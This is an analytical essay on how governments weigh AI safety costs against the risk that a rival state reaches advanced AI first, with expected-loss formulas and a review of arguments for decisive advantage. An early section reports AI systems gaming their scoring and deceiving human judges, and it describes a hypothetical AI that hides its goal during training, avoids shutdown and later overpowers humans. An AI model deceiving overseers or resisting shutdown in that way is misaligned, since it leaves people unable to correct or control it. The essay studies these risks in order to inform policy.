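# Rival-State AI Dominance in National Cost-Benefit Calculations About AI Safety

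## How a government counting only its own citizens values preventing an AI catastrophe

In a national cost-benefit calculation about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, a government weighs its people's gain from a lower chance of disaster against what the country gives up by taking precautions. Precautions cost money and can slow development, which may let a rival state reach advanced AI first and use the advantage against the country. Many officials and company leaders give that possibility as their reason for resisting stricter safety measures.

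Advanced AI means AI that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Many writers say artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead, or superintelligence for AI well beyond human ability. Since September 2026 the US administration has used "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the term in a recent federal document may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

### What loss of control means

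A developer loses control of an AI system when the system pursues goals that nobody intended and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Unintended goals already occur. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score higher, and behaviour that nobody wanted can earn a high score. Shulman and Thornley list several cases in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of the academic book *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). One program paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another used a camera trick to make human judges believe that a robot hand was doing its task.

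Sometimes a system learns the wrong goal and training gives no sign of it. Researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model still navigated the stage well, but it headed for the far right because it had learned to go there.

These failures did little harm because people could shut the system down or change the scoring. Shulman and Thornley expect these remedies to work less well as AI systems begin to understand the wider world and act in it. A powerful system could learn that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, whatever that goal was. It would then have reason to perform well in training, hide its goal, and wait until AI systems together were strong enough to defeat any human response.

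A government that counts only its own citizens has much the same stake in preventing a loss of control in a foreign laboratory as in one at home, though it has far less say over the foreign one. An AI that has escaped its developers' control does not obey their government either, and it could kill people on a large scale by means that cross borders, such as an engineered disease.

### Putting a price on a small cut in risk

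Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's costs and benefits to a society in money, and favours the policy if the benefits are larger. An uncertain benefit counts at its expected value, which is its size multiplied by its probability. *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) sets the rules for US federal programmes. It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises agencies' spending and regulations. Its standard test is net present value, which is benefits minus costs after discounting future sums at a yearly rate. At OMB's base rate of 7 percent above inflation, $100 of benefit ten years from now counts as about $51 today.

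OMB requires analysts to count as a cost what resources would have earned in their most productive alternative use. A rule that left an AI company's chips idle for a month would therefore have a cost even if the government spent nothing.

To compare deaths with dollars, agencies use the value of a statistical life, the amount a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. Economists estimate it by looking at what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or how much extra they earn for dangerous work, and inferring what they would pay for a slightly smaller chance of dying. The current figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes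 rise.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year from some hazard, so that on average one will die. If each would pay $1,420 to eliminate the hazard, the group would pay $14.2 million, which is the value of one statistical life.

### Whose lives count

The US Office of Management and Budget tells analysts to focus on "benefits and costs accruing to the citizens of the United States" and to report effects abroad separately. An American programme that saved a million foreigners and no Americans would show no benefit in the main result.

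This rule lapsed in November 2023, when the Biden administration replaced both Circular A-94 and its companion for regulations, Circular A-4. The new A-4 let agencies count effects on noncitizens living abroad in some cases, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. The Trump administration reversed both changes in 2025. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, directed OMB to restore the 2003 A-4, and OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text on 8 April. The older A-94 is in use, as OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) shows by updating one of its appendices through December 2026.

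A federal programme of AI safety research would fall under A-94, while a rule requiring companies to test their models would fall mainly under A-4. The 2003 version of A-4 refers to citizens and residents, and A-94 refers only to citizens. That difference hardly matters for a catastrophe, because an analyst following either document leaves out about 96 percent of the world's population.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

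Shulman and Thornley think that foreign lives matter morally, but they leave those lives out of their main calculation to find out whether the benefits to the United States alone justify the cost of preventing catastrophe.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Most of their probabilities come from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose estimates for the next hundred years are 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic and 10 percent for one from AI. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 percent chance that such AI, if developed, would lead to an existential catastrophe. Shulman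 and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, and other forecasters' numbers differ a good deal.

If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one occurs this century is about 17 percent. Spread evenly over ten decades, that is a 1.85 percent chance in the next decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in nine. After accounting for people who will die of something else first, the average American alive today has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

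The programme's listed items add up to about $320 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. Most of the money would go to pandemic defence. About $176 billion would extend the biodefence plan in the Biden administration's 2023 budget to a full decade, and $122 billion would build and run a network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance would get up to $10 billion, as would measures against nuclear war.

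They assume, without deriving the number, that all this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to picture a very large set of worlds that fit present evidence about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 lives in expectation across 330 million people. At $7 million a life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 percent, against a cost of $400 billion. Nearly every assumption in this calculation makes the programme look less worthwhile. Seven million dollars was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, when its central figure was $11.8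 million. Seven percent was the highest discount rate in official use, and the calculation places the whole cost at the start and the whole benefit at the end.

This case does not depend on counting people who do not yet exist. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk comes from longtermists, who hold that the long-run future deserves far more weight than it gets. One strong version of their argument holds that extinction would prevent so many future lives that almost any sacrifice today would be worth a minuscule reduction in its probability. Shulman and Thornley doubt that voters would tolerate a government that acted on this. They calculate that about 80 percent of the American life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025. These Americans' share of the benefit is $517 billion, which alone exceeds the cost.

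The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The third row uses the current $14.2 million in Shulman and Thornley's formula. This makes the programme look slightly better than it should, because prices have risen since they estimated its cost.

| Cut in risk over the decade | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit to Americans | Benefit per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
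| 0.1 points, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $14.2 million | 7% | $1.31 trillion | 3.3 |
| 0.5 points (Shulman and Thornley's own best guess) | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley's result depends on their assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is the figure with the least evidence behind it. The 1.85 percent risk doesn't enter the final calculation and serves only to make the cut look modest, at about a twentieth of the total. On the most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points, so it would fail if the cut were half what they assume. With the current value of a statistical life, break-even falls to about 0.03 points.

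The AI part of the case is much harder to refute. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion of AI safety work pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000. Spreading the AI risk evenly over a century gives about 1 percent per decade, which probably understates the risk in the present decade. Someone who expects advanced AI within ten years and accepts Ord's reasoning should start from something like the 20 percent chance of catastrophe that Ord assigns if advanced AI arrives.

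Another worry is that Shulman and Thornley count Ord's whole 10 percent as events that kill billions. Humanity could also lose its long-term potential without mass death, for example if AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive. The value of a statistical life is a reasonable way to value small changes in each person's risk of death, and the change here is small enough, at five or six chances in 10,000 over a decade. But it doesn't put a value on avoiding a future in which people survive without any say in how the world is run.

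Counting only Americans also limits what the United States will pay for. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, of which 181,500, or under 4 percent, are American. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that achieves this cut for $1 trillion. On their cautious figures, the United States should not pay for it alone, but each country in a coalition that split the bill would come out ahead.

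### The loss that the calculation leaves out

The $400 billion programme costs almost nothing but money. Developing vaccine prototypes does not delay AI companies, and neither does funding alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Stronger protection against loss of control could well delay them, for example by requiring months of extra testing before a release or limiting how large a system a company may train. Shulman and Thornley write that safety will probably require cautious deployment, and they warn that competing companies and nations may cut corners in a race to build AGI. But their calculation leaves out what happens to Americans if the United States is careful and another country builds AGI first.

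In much of the policy debate, the loss people talk about most is a rival state building advanced AI first, keeping it under control, and using it to dictate terms to everyone else. Most of the people harmed would still be alive, so the value of a statistical life captures little of the harm. OMB's Circular A-94 doesn't offer a ready substitute. It lists defence systems as a common case in which analysts cannot put a dollar value on the benefits, so they take the goal as given and look for the cheapest way to reach it. That procedure fails when a single measure, such as an extra month of testing, makes a catastrophe less likely but a rival's victory more likely.

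The United States and China are the main case, although the reasoning applies to any state with a serious rival. In late 2026, American companies offer the most capable models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best models that anyone can download and run. Because the gap is only months, the delay from a safety measure could decide which country achieves AI dominance first.

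## Adding the loss from a rival state's victory to the calculation

A race for advanced AI can end in three ways for a country's citizens: their own developers get there first and keep the AI under control, a rival's developers do so, or whoever gets there first loses control, which would be ruinous for everybody. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use these outcomes to work out when a state gains by halting development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". Leaving out the loss from a rival's victory isn't much better, so the calculation should include both losses.

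### A formula with two losses

The model below is deliberately simple and new, although two published models closely resemble it. It measures every loss relative to the best outcome, a safe win by the country's own developers. The catastrophe loss, D, is what citizens lose if advanced AI escapes control or causes mass death. The dominance loss, R, is what they lose if a rival state safely gets advanced AI first and uses the advantage against them.

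If the country's own developers arrive first, citizens suffer the catastrophe loss with some probability, the own risk. If the rival's developers arrive first, citizens suffer the catastrophe loss with a different probability, the rival risk, and otherwise they suffer the dominance loss. The expected loss is the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each country is to arrive first. With p for the win probability, the chance that the country's own developers get there before the rival's:

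Expected loss = p × own risk × D + (1 − p) × [rival risk × D + (1 − rival risk) × R]

D appears in both halves because a loss of control abroad threatens citizens about as much as one at home. R counts only when the rival keeps control, since a government that has lost control of its AI can't use it to dominate anyone.

Only the ratio of the two losses matters for comparing policies, so D can be set at 1. R is then the loss from foreign dominance as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe, and no dollar value for foreign dominance is needed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls the same ratio "enmity". It assigns a team a payoff of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 minus enmity for another team's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and above 1 it prefers the disaster.

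Roussel and colleagues use a different scale, on which a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. Relative to a safe win, the dominance loss is therefore W and the catastrophe loss is 1 + C. A winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which C is about 2.3 has a loss ratio of 0.3.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the ratio at 1 in its model but acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, because most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AIs.

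### A worked example

Suppose foreign dominance is three-tenths as bad as a catastrophe, so R is 0.3, and the country has an 80 percent chance of arriving first. Its own risk is 10 percent and the rival's is 15 percent. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates.

If the country's own developers arrive first, the expected loss is 0.10. If the rival's do, it is 0.405, with 0.15 from catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.3 from the rival's dominance. Weighting these two losses by 80 and 20 percent gives an overall expected loss of 0.161. About half of that (0.080) comes from the country's own developers losing control, 0.051 from the rival's safe victory, and 0.030 from the rival losing control.

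Suppose a safety measure, such as longer testing before release, would cut the state's own risk from 10 to 8 percent. The measure's value depends on how it affects the race with the rival state.

| Effect of the measure on the race | Own risk | Win probability | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 10% | 80% | 0.161 | |
| Costs no lead | 8% | 80% | 0.145 | 0.016 |
| Costs some lead | 8% | 78% | 0.1515 | 0.0095 |
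| Adds to the lead | 8% | 82% | 0.1385 | 0.0225 |
| Breaks even | 8% | 75.1% | 0.161 | 0 |

A two-point change in the win probability lowers or raises the measure's benefit by about 41 percent, even though its effect on safety is the same. A safety measure can add to the country's lead if, for instance, it also makes the country's models harder to steal. The measure stops being worthwhile once it lowers the win probability by 4.9 points.

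Shulman and Thornley's assumptions allow a rough conversion into money. Their catastrophe kills about 55 percent of Americans, so a saving of 0.0095 corresponds to roughly 1.7 million American lives in expectation. At $14.2 million a life, that is about $24 trillion before discounting. This dollar figure is unreliable, because the value of a statistical life suits much smaller changes in risk, but no testing programme costs anywhere near that much. If the inputs are even roughly right, a government will use up the lead it can spare long before it runs out of money, so it should worry more about reducing its chance of winning than about what safety measures cost.

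### Where the dominance loss enters

Subtracting the expected loss with the measure from the expected loss without it, and keeping D at 1, gives a shorter expression:

Benefit = p × cut in own risk − lost win probability × (expected loss if the rival arrives first − own risk after the measure)

In the example with a two-point loss, this is 0.80 × 0.02 minus 0.02 × (0.405 − 0.08), or 0.016 minus 0.0065.

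R appears only inside the brackets, as part of the loss if the rival arrives first, and the bracketed amount is multiplied by how much the measure lowers the country's chance of winning. If the measure doesn't change that chance, R doesn't affect the measure's benefit. Doubling R to 0.6 raises the country's expected loss from 0.161 to 0.212, but the measure that doesn't shorten the country's lead still reduces expected loss by 0.016.

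So the harm from a Chinese victory counts against an American safety rule only if the rule would make that victory more likely. If it would, each percentage point of added risk matters more the worse the victory would be. Scott Alexander disputes that safety rules would have this effect in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025). Someone can agree with him and still think that Chinese dominance would be a disaster, and the more they fear it, the more they should favor safety measures that add to the American lead.

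Armstrong and colleagues' model has the same property. When a team slightly reduces its precautions, it becomes slightly more likely to win, and the value of that extra chance is the team's safety level multiplied by enmity. The team must weigh this gain against the extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. Enmity affects only the value of the extra chance of winning.

The shorter expression also shows that a domestic measure is worth less to a country that will probably lose. The cut of two percentage points saves 0.016 rather than 0.02 because the rival has a 20 percent chance of arriving first, and in that case the formula includes no benefit from the country's own precautions.

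The same arithmetic applies to cutting corners. Suppose developers could move faster by dropping some tests, but doing so would raise own risk from 10 to 12 percent. Citizens gain only if the extra speed adds more than 5.6 percentage points to the win probability. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues without numbers that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Grace compares the countries to cities that are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, without knowing whether it contains treasure or enemy agents. A city can't settle whether to bring its horse in just by seeing that other cities are doing the same.

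### When citizens would be better off if the rival won

A government that wants to win can still accept a lower chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state does best to pause while its rival races on, because the leader has a good chance of winning anyway and fears a catastrophe more than losing. In the example above, a pause that eliminated the state's own risk would be worth giving up as much as 19.8 percentage points of win probability.

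However, once own risk passes 40.5 percent, citizens are better off if the rival arrives first. Their expected loss is 0.405 if the rival arrives first and equal to own risk if their own developers do. If own risk were stuck at 50 percent and their country had an 80 percent chance of winning, their expected loss would be 0.481, and it would fall to 0.405 if the country dropped out of the race.

This result requires a large difference in risk between the two countries. With R at 0.3 and rival risk at 15 percent, own risk has to be 25.5 percentage points higher than rival risk before a country prefers that its rival build advanced AI first. If the risks are equal and R is above zero, it never prefers this, because the rival building first brings the same chance of catastrophe plus a chance of dominance. Someone who thinks AI is very hard to control will usually expect Chinese developers to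 struggle with it too, so they have a strong reason to want nobody to build advanced AI yet, but no reason to want China to build it first.

*China won't win the AI race* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a reason why rival risk could be lower than own risk, but no grounds for a gap of 25 points. It argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so intent on keeping power that it might stop an uncontrollable AI sooner than the American government would. The author asks whether people who think a rogue AI is much likelier than an obedient one should therefore want China to take the lead, and instinctively recoils from the idea. The author also acknowledges an obvious weakness in the argument, which is that an official in an authoritarian state who notices a problem may keep quiet for fear of being labelled a troublemaker.

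Even a government that accepted such a gap would have better options than losing on purpose. It could spend heavily to reduce its own risk, or seek an agreement under which neither country proceeds.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described this choice early on, in a 2021 post on the blog Cold Takes, *How to make the best of the most important century?* The post concerns AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. In his "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing such AI too fast or too recklessly, and the remedy is to slow down and coordinate. In his "competition" frame, the most important factor is which governments and companies get it first, because they will make the crucial decisions afterwards. People in one frame often regard actions favoured in the other, such as speeding up a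 national AI industry, as harmful.

Each frame corresponds to a simplified version of the formula. If both countries' risk of catastrophe is close to zero, the formula reduces to (1 − p) × R, and the only way to help citizens is to win. If R is tiny compared with D, the expected loss depends on the chance that somebody loses control, and winning matters only if the two countries differ in how careful they are. Karnofsky was thinking about humanity's long-run future rather than one country's citizens, but the same disagreement arises in both cases.

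Karnofsky took both frames seriously but worried that people would overrate competition by default. He argued that people find beating the bad guys more exciting than avoiding a shared accident, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. He also argued that building AI faster is profitable and that misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These are one observer's impressions of human psychology, and they show at most that the competition frame would be popular even if it were wrong.

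He thought people could choose between the frames more easily if they knew more about how hard it is to build AI that does what its developers intend. An informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk gave him little help, as their estimates of the risk from such failures ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent. When the two countries' risks are equal, each point of win probability is worth R multiplied by the chance that the winner keeps control, so a point is worth 19 times as much at a risk of 5 percent as at a risk of 95 percent.

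The frames can also support the same policy. Karnofsky noted that a cautious person may want haste now so that one country gains a big enough lead to take its time later. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he called an American lead a legitimate goal, though he would not want the United States to use it to "crush everyone". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay on Anthropic's safety policy, he opposes getting responsible developers to slow down when others won't. He wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain".

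In the formula's terms, that means looking for measures that cut own risk a lot for each point of win probability lost. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it. His argument is mainly about companies. An American company that slows down on its own may lose ground mostly to other American companies, and that need not change the national win probability.

### What the formula leaves out

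Since p and 1 − p add up to 1, the formula covers only cases in which one of the two countries reaches advanced AI. But progress may stall, or the two governments may agree to stop. Citizens would then avoid both losses but miss the medical and economic gains of a safe win. The formula has no term for those missed gains, so a government can't use it to judge whether a joint halt is better than a race.

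There may also be several winners, or a winner whose advantage doesn't last. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. In a 2025 essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz writes that if neither side gained such an advantage, the result might be a standoff between two heavily armed powers, with proxy wars and displays of force like those of the Cold War.

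A less decisive victory makes R smaller, but it also lets the loser go on to build advanced AI, which creates a second risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues list this among the complications their model omits. If both countries in the example eventually built advanced AI, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23.5 percent. Each country's own risk would then matter even if its rival built advanced AI first.

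The calculation also leaves out the risk of war, which could begin before anyone wins. A state that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack while it still can. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI might help one side find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine the other side's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods. Even then, a state that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quick to fire in a crisis. The table above shows only the benefit of a measure that raises the win probability from 80 to 82 percent, but the added risk of war could outweigh that benefit if the larger lead frightens the rival enough.

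Finally, the formula assumes that the rival's behaviour stays fixed. If American developers speed up, Chinese developers may drop precautions to keep pace, which would raise rival risk and cancel some of the gain in win probability. If American developers slow down, their rivals might relax or try to overtake them. Either response would change the 4.9-point break-even figure, and predicting the response requires a model in which both states choose how to act.

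## How a technical lead could become dominance over other states

The formula includes the same dominance loss whenever a rival state safely builds advanced AI first. But a rival's better AI model doesn't by itself harm people in other countries. The loss occurs only if the rival turns its technical lead into power over those countries, which takes several steps.

### The chain from a better model to power over other states

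| Step | What it needs | What the rival has if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in models speeds up AI research | AI does much of the work of building better AI, and other countries can't quickly copy the results | A better product, perhaps for a few months |
| Faster research brings economic and military superiority | The country can build the factories, weapons and organisations that put its AI to use | The best models, but little power outside software |
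| Superiority becomes a decisive advantage | The country can defeat every other state's defences, including nuclear weapons | A stronger economy and army than its rivals, who can still defend themselves |
| The country coerces other states | Its government still controls the AI and chooses to use it this way | Power that it can't or won't use |

If each step had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still doubt the conclusion, though these numbers are only illustrative. The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. For example, AI that greatly sped up its own development would make it much more likely that a country could build superior weapons and use them to get around other countries' defences.

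In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that losing a race would be far less frightening if the winner gained no decisive advantage, because the other countries could resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

### The case that a lead would be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *The free world must prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of AI scientists and engineers, each smarter than any human, completing a century of military research in under ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet it lost over 3,000 tanks while the coalition lost 31. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one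 to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly.

He also expects the leading country to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. A dictator with this power might rule permanently, because robot police and soldiers would never join a coup or a rebellion.

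The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology wins battles, but weaker evidence for the other steps from a technical lead to dominance over other states. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had already built and deployed its better equipment, and it left Saddam Hussein in power after winning.

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared powerful AI to a new country of 10 million people, all of them Nobel-level experts in every field. He said such a country would speed up science and the economy, and could also control swarms of drones and analyse intelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay in favour of slower AI development, he writes that Chinese projects that kept their AI under control would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones (quoted in Bauschard, *The Race to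 What?*, 2026).

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a US Senate subcommittee about a faster route to dominance. AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that its first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. Mitre presented this as a possibility to plan for. Even after such an attack, a country that couldn't retaliate with a cyberattack might still have missiles it could use.

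Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the good scenario, the US government closes loopholes in its chip export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its models to use faster than the United States does, its military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure, and its cheap data centres win customers, especially in poorer countries.

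Anthropic's bad scenario includes little of the chain. The introduction mentions China overtaking the United States, but in the scenario Chinese models stay slightly behind and China doesn't conquer any other country. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The company has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

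### What a country leads in, and by how much

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, argues that a lead in AI matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. Countries can lead in different ways. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A lead can also be brief, since the best model in September may lose its place in October. But if Chinese AI could break into American weapons systems, and American defenders could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them, China would have a serious advantage regardless of benchmark scores.

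He calls Amodei's argument an "incomplete link chain", a phrase from competitive debating, because it goes from a Chinese lead to military domination without explaining the steps in between. That is a fair criticism of the passage he quotes. Amodei's only example is drones, and a country that wants many drones needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a good AI model.

The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to assume that reaching some level gives a country power over every country below it, but progress may be too gradual for any single step to have that effect.

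If so, the win probability in the formula is too crude, because it doesn't distinguish between a rival that arrives a week early and one that arrives two years early. Suppose a safety measure delays American developers by a month, and they lose first place as a result. The rival's lead is then less than a month, since the Americans would otherwise have won, and a lead that short is dangerous only if it can grow.

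### Whether a lead grows or shrinks

Followers have several ways to catch up. Each further gain at the frontier may take more computing power and data than the last, while a follower can learn from what the leader has already done. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Spies can also steal the leader's model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most observers place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers. A government that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

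Anthropic describes much of this as already happening. It says Chinese companies are close behind the frontier because they have talent, use smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and distil models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily steal the key American research secrets. If rivals can catch up this easily, the United States will find a lead hard to keep, and so will China unless its laboratories guard their secrets better.

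The main reply is that AI may soon do most AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had been drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. Distillation also becomes harder if the leader keeps its best model for its own research and sells access only to weaker ones.

Suppose a rival is six months ahead, and its research becomes four times faster once its AI can do the work. Four is the middle of the range that Sytsma (2026) uses in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study. In the six months before the follower reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. If both countries then continue at this speed, the follower stays six months behind, but that gap now equals two years of progress at the old pace. The gap keeps widening if each improvement makes the next one come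 faster, and it narrows if improvements become harder to find.

Computing power could have a similar effect. Anthropic argues that a country with more chips can run more experiments and so develop better algorithms, which make its chips more productive. It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. This makes a lasting American lead more plausible and a lasting Chinese lead less plausible.

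Sytsma modelled how a temporary head start in AI could become a lasting economic gap. In the model, two blocs differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with head starts of 3 to 24 months, drawing the unknown quantities evenly from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In 96 percent of these extreme cases, AI accelerated its own improvement.

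The percentages are shares of simulated runs and depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. With self-improving AI, a 100-fold gap took about ten years to appear on average, much longer than Aschenbrenner's months, but waiting was still risky for the follower. Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, mainly by restricting the leader's chips and supply chains. The strongest response prevented the gap in 12 percent of those runs with self-improving AI and 93 percent of those without it. Sytsma assumes throughout that AI stays under control and can replace any worker, and stresses that economic dominance does not imply that the leader could coerce other states.

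Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object most strongly to the assumption of control, because they expect very fast self-improvement to make a loss of control more likely. That raises rival risk in the formula. If it rose from 15 to 50 percent in the earlier example, with R still at 0.3, the expected loss from the rival's dominance would fall from 0.255 to 0.15, but the total expected loss if the rival arrived first would rise from 0.405 to 0.65. Citizens would have less reason to fear foreign rule and more reason to fear a catastrophe. American developers who relied on such self-improvement would create the same danger at home.

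### From better models to stronger armies

A country with the best AI still has to put it to use. Mitre told the Senate that in the history of military innovation, adopting a new technology has mattered more than inventing it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite similar work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

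James Fearon explains why adoption takes time in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Suppose an AI produces a brilliant idea for a swarm of drones. Building the factories and reorganising an army around the new weapon both involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and that this will depend more on the country's government and society than on its AI.

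Cyberattacks are the clearest exception, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. Anthropic expects governments to deploy some new military capabilities within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. But defenders benefit too. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. A country that gets such a model first has an advantage until others have repaired their software.

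Aschenbrenner answers that AI will run the factories as well. He thinks that once robots can do physical work, economies could grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader could outproduce everyone else. This might happen, but the argument then also depends on the leader having advanced robots and enough time to build them in huge numbers.

If adoption decides the contest, the United States can't count on winning with better models alone. Aschenbrenner himself noted that China had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. The argument also weakens the common objection that safety measures help rivals win, because an extra month of testing delays a model's release but has little effect on how fast a country builds power stations and drone factories.

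### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Aschenbrenner and Fearon disagree most sharply about nuclear weapons. Fearon's favourite example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and America's greater strength has not forced its government to give them up. He argues that nuclear weapons would likewise protect a state from conquest by a nuclear rival with an enormous economic lead from AI, unless the rival could destroy them in a surprise strike or build a near-perfect defence against them.

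Both require near certainty. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 300 is about 5 percent. At 99.9 percent per warhead, that chance rises to 74 percent, which leaves a one-in-four chance that the attacker loses at least one city.

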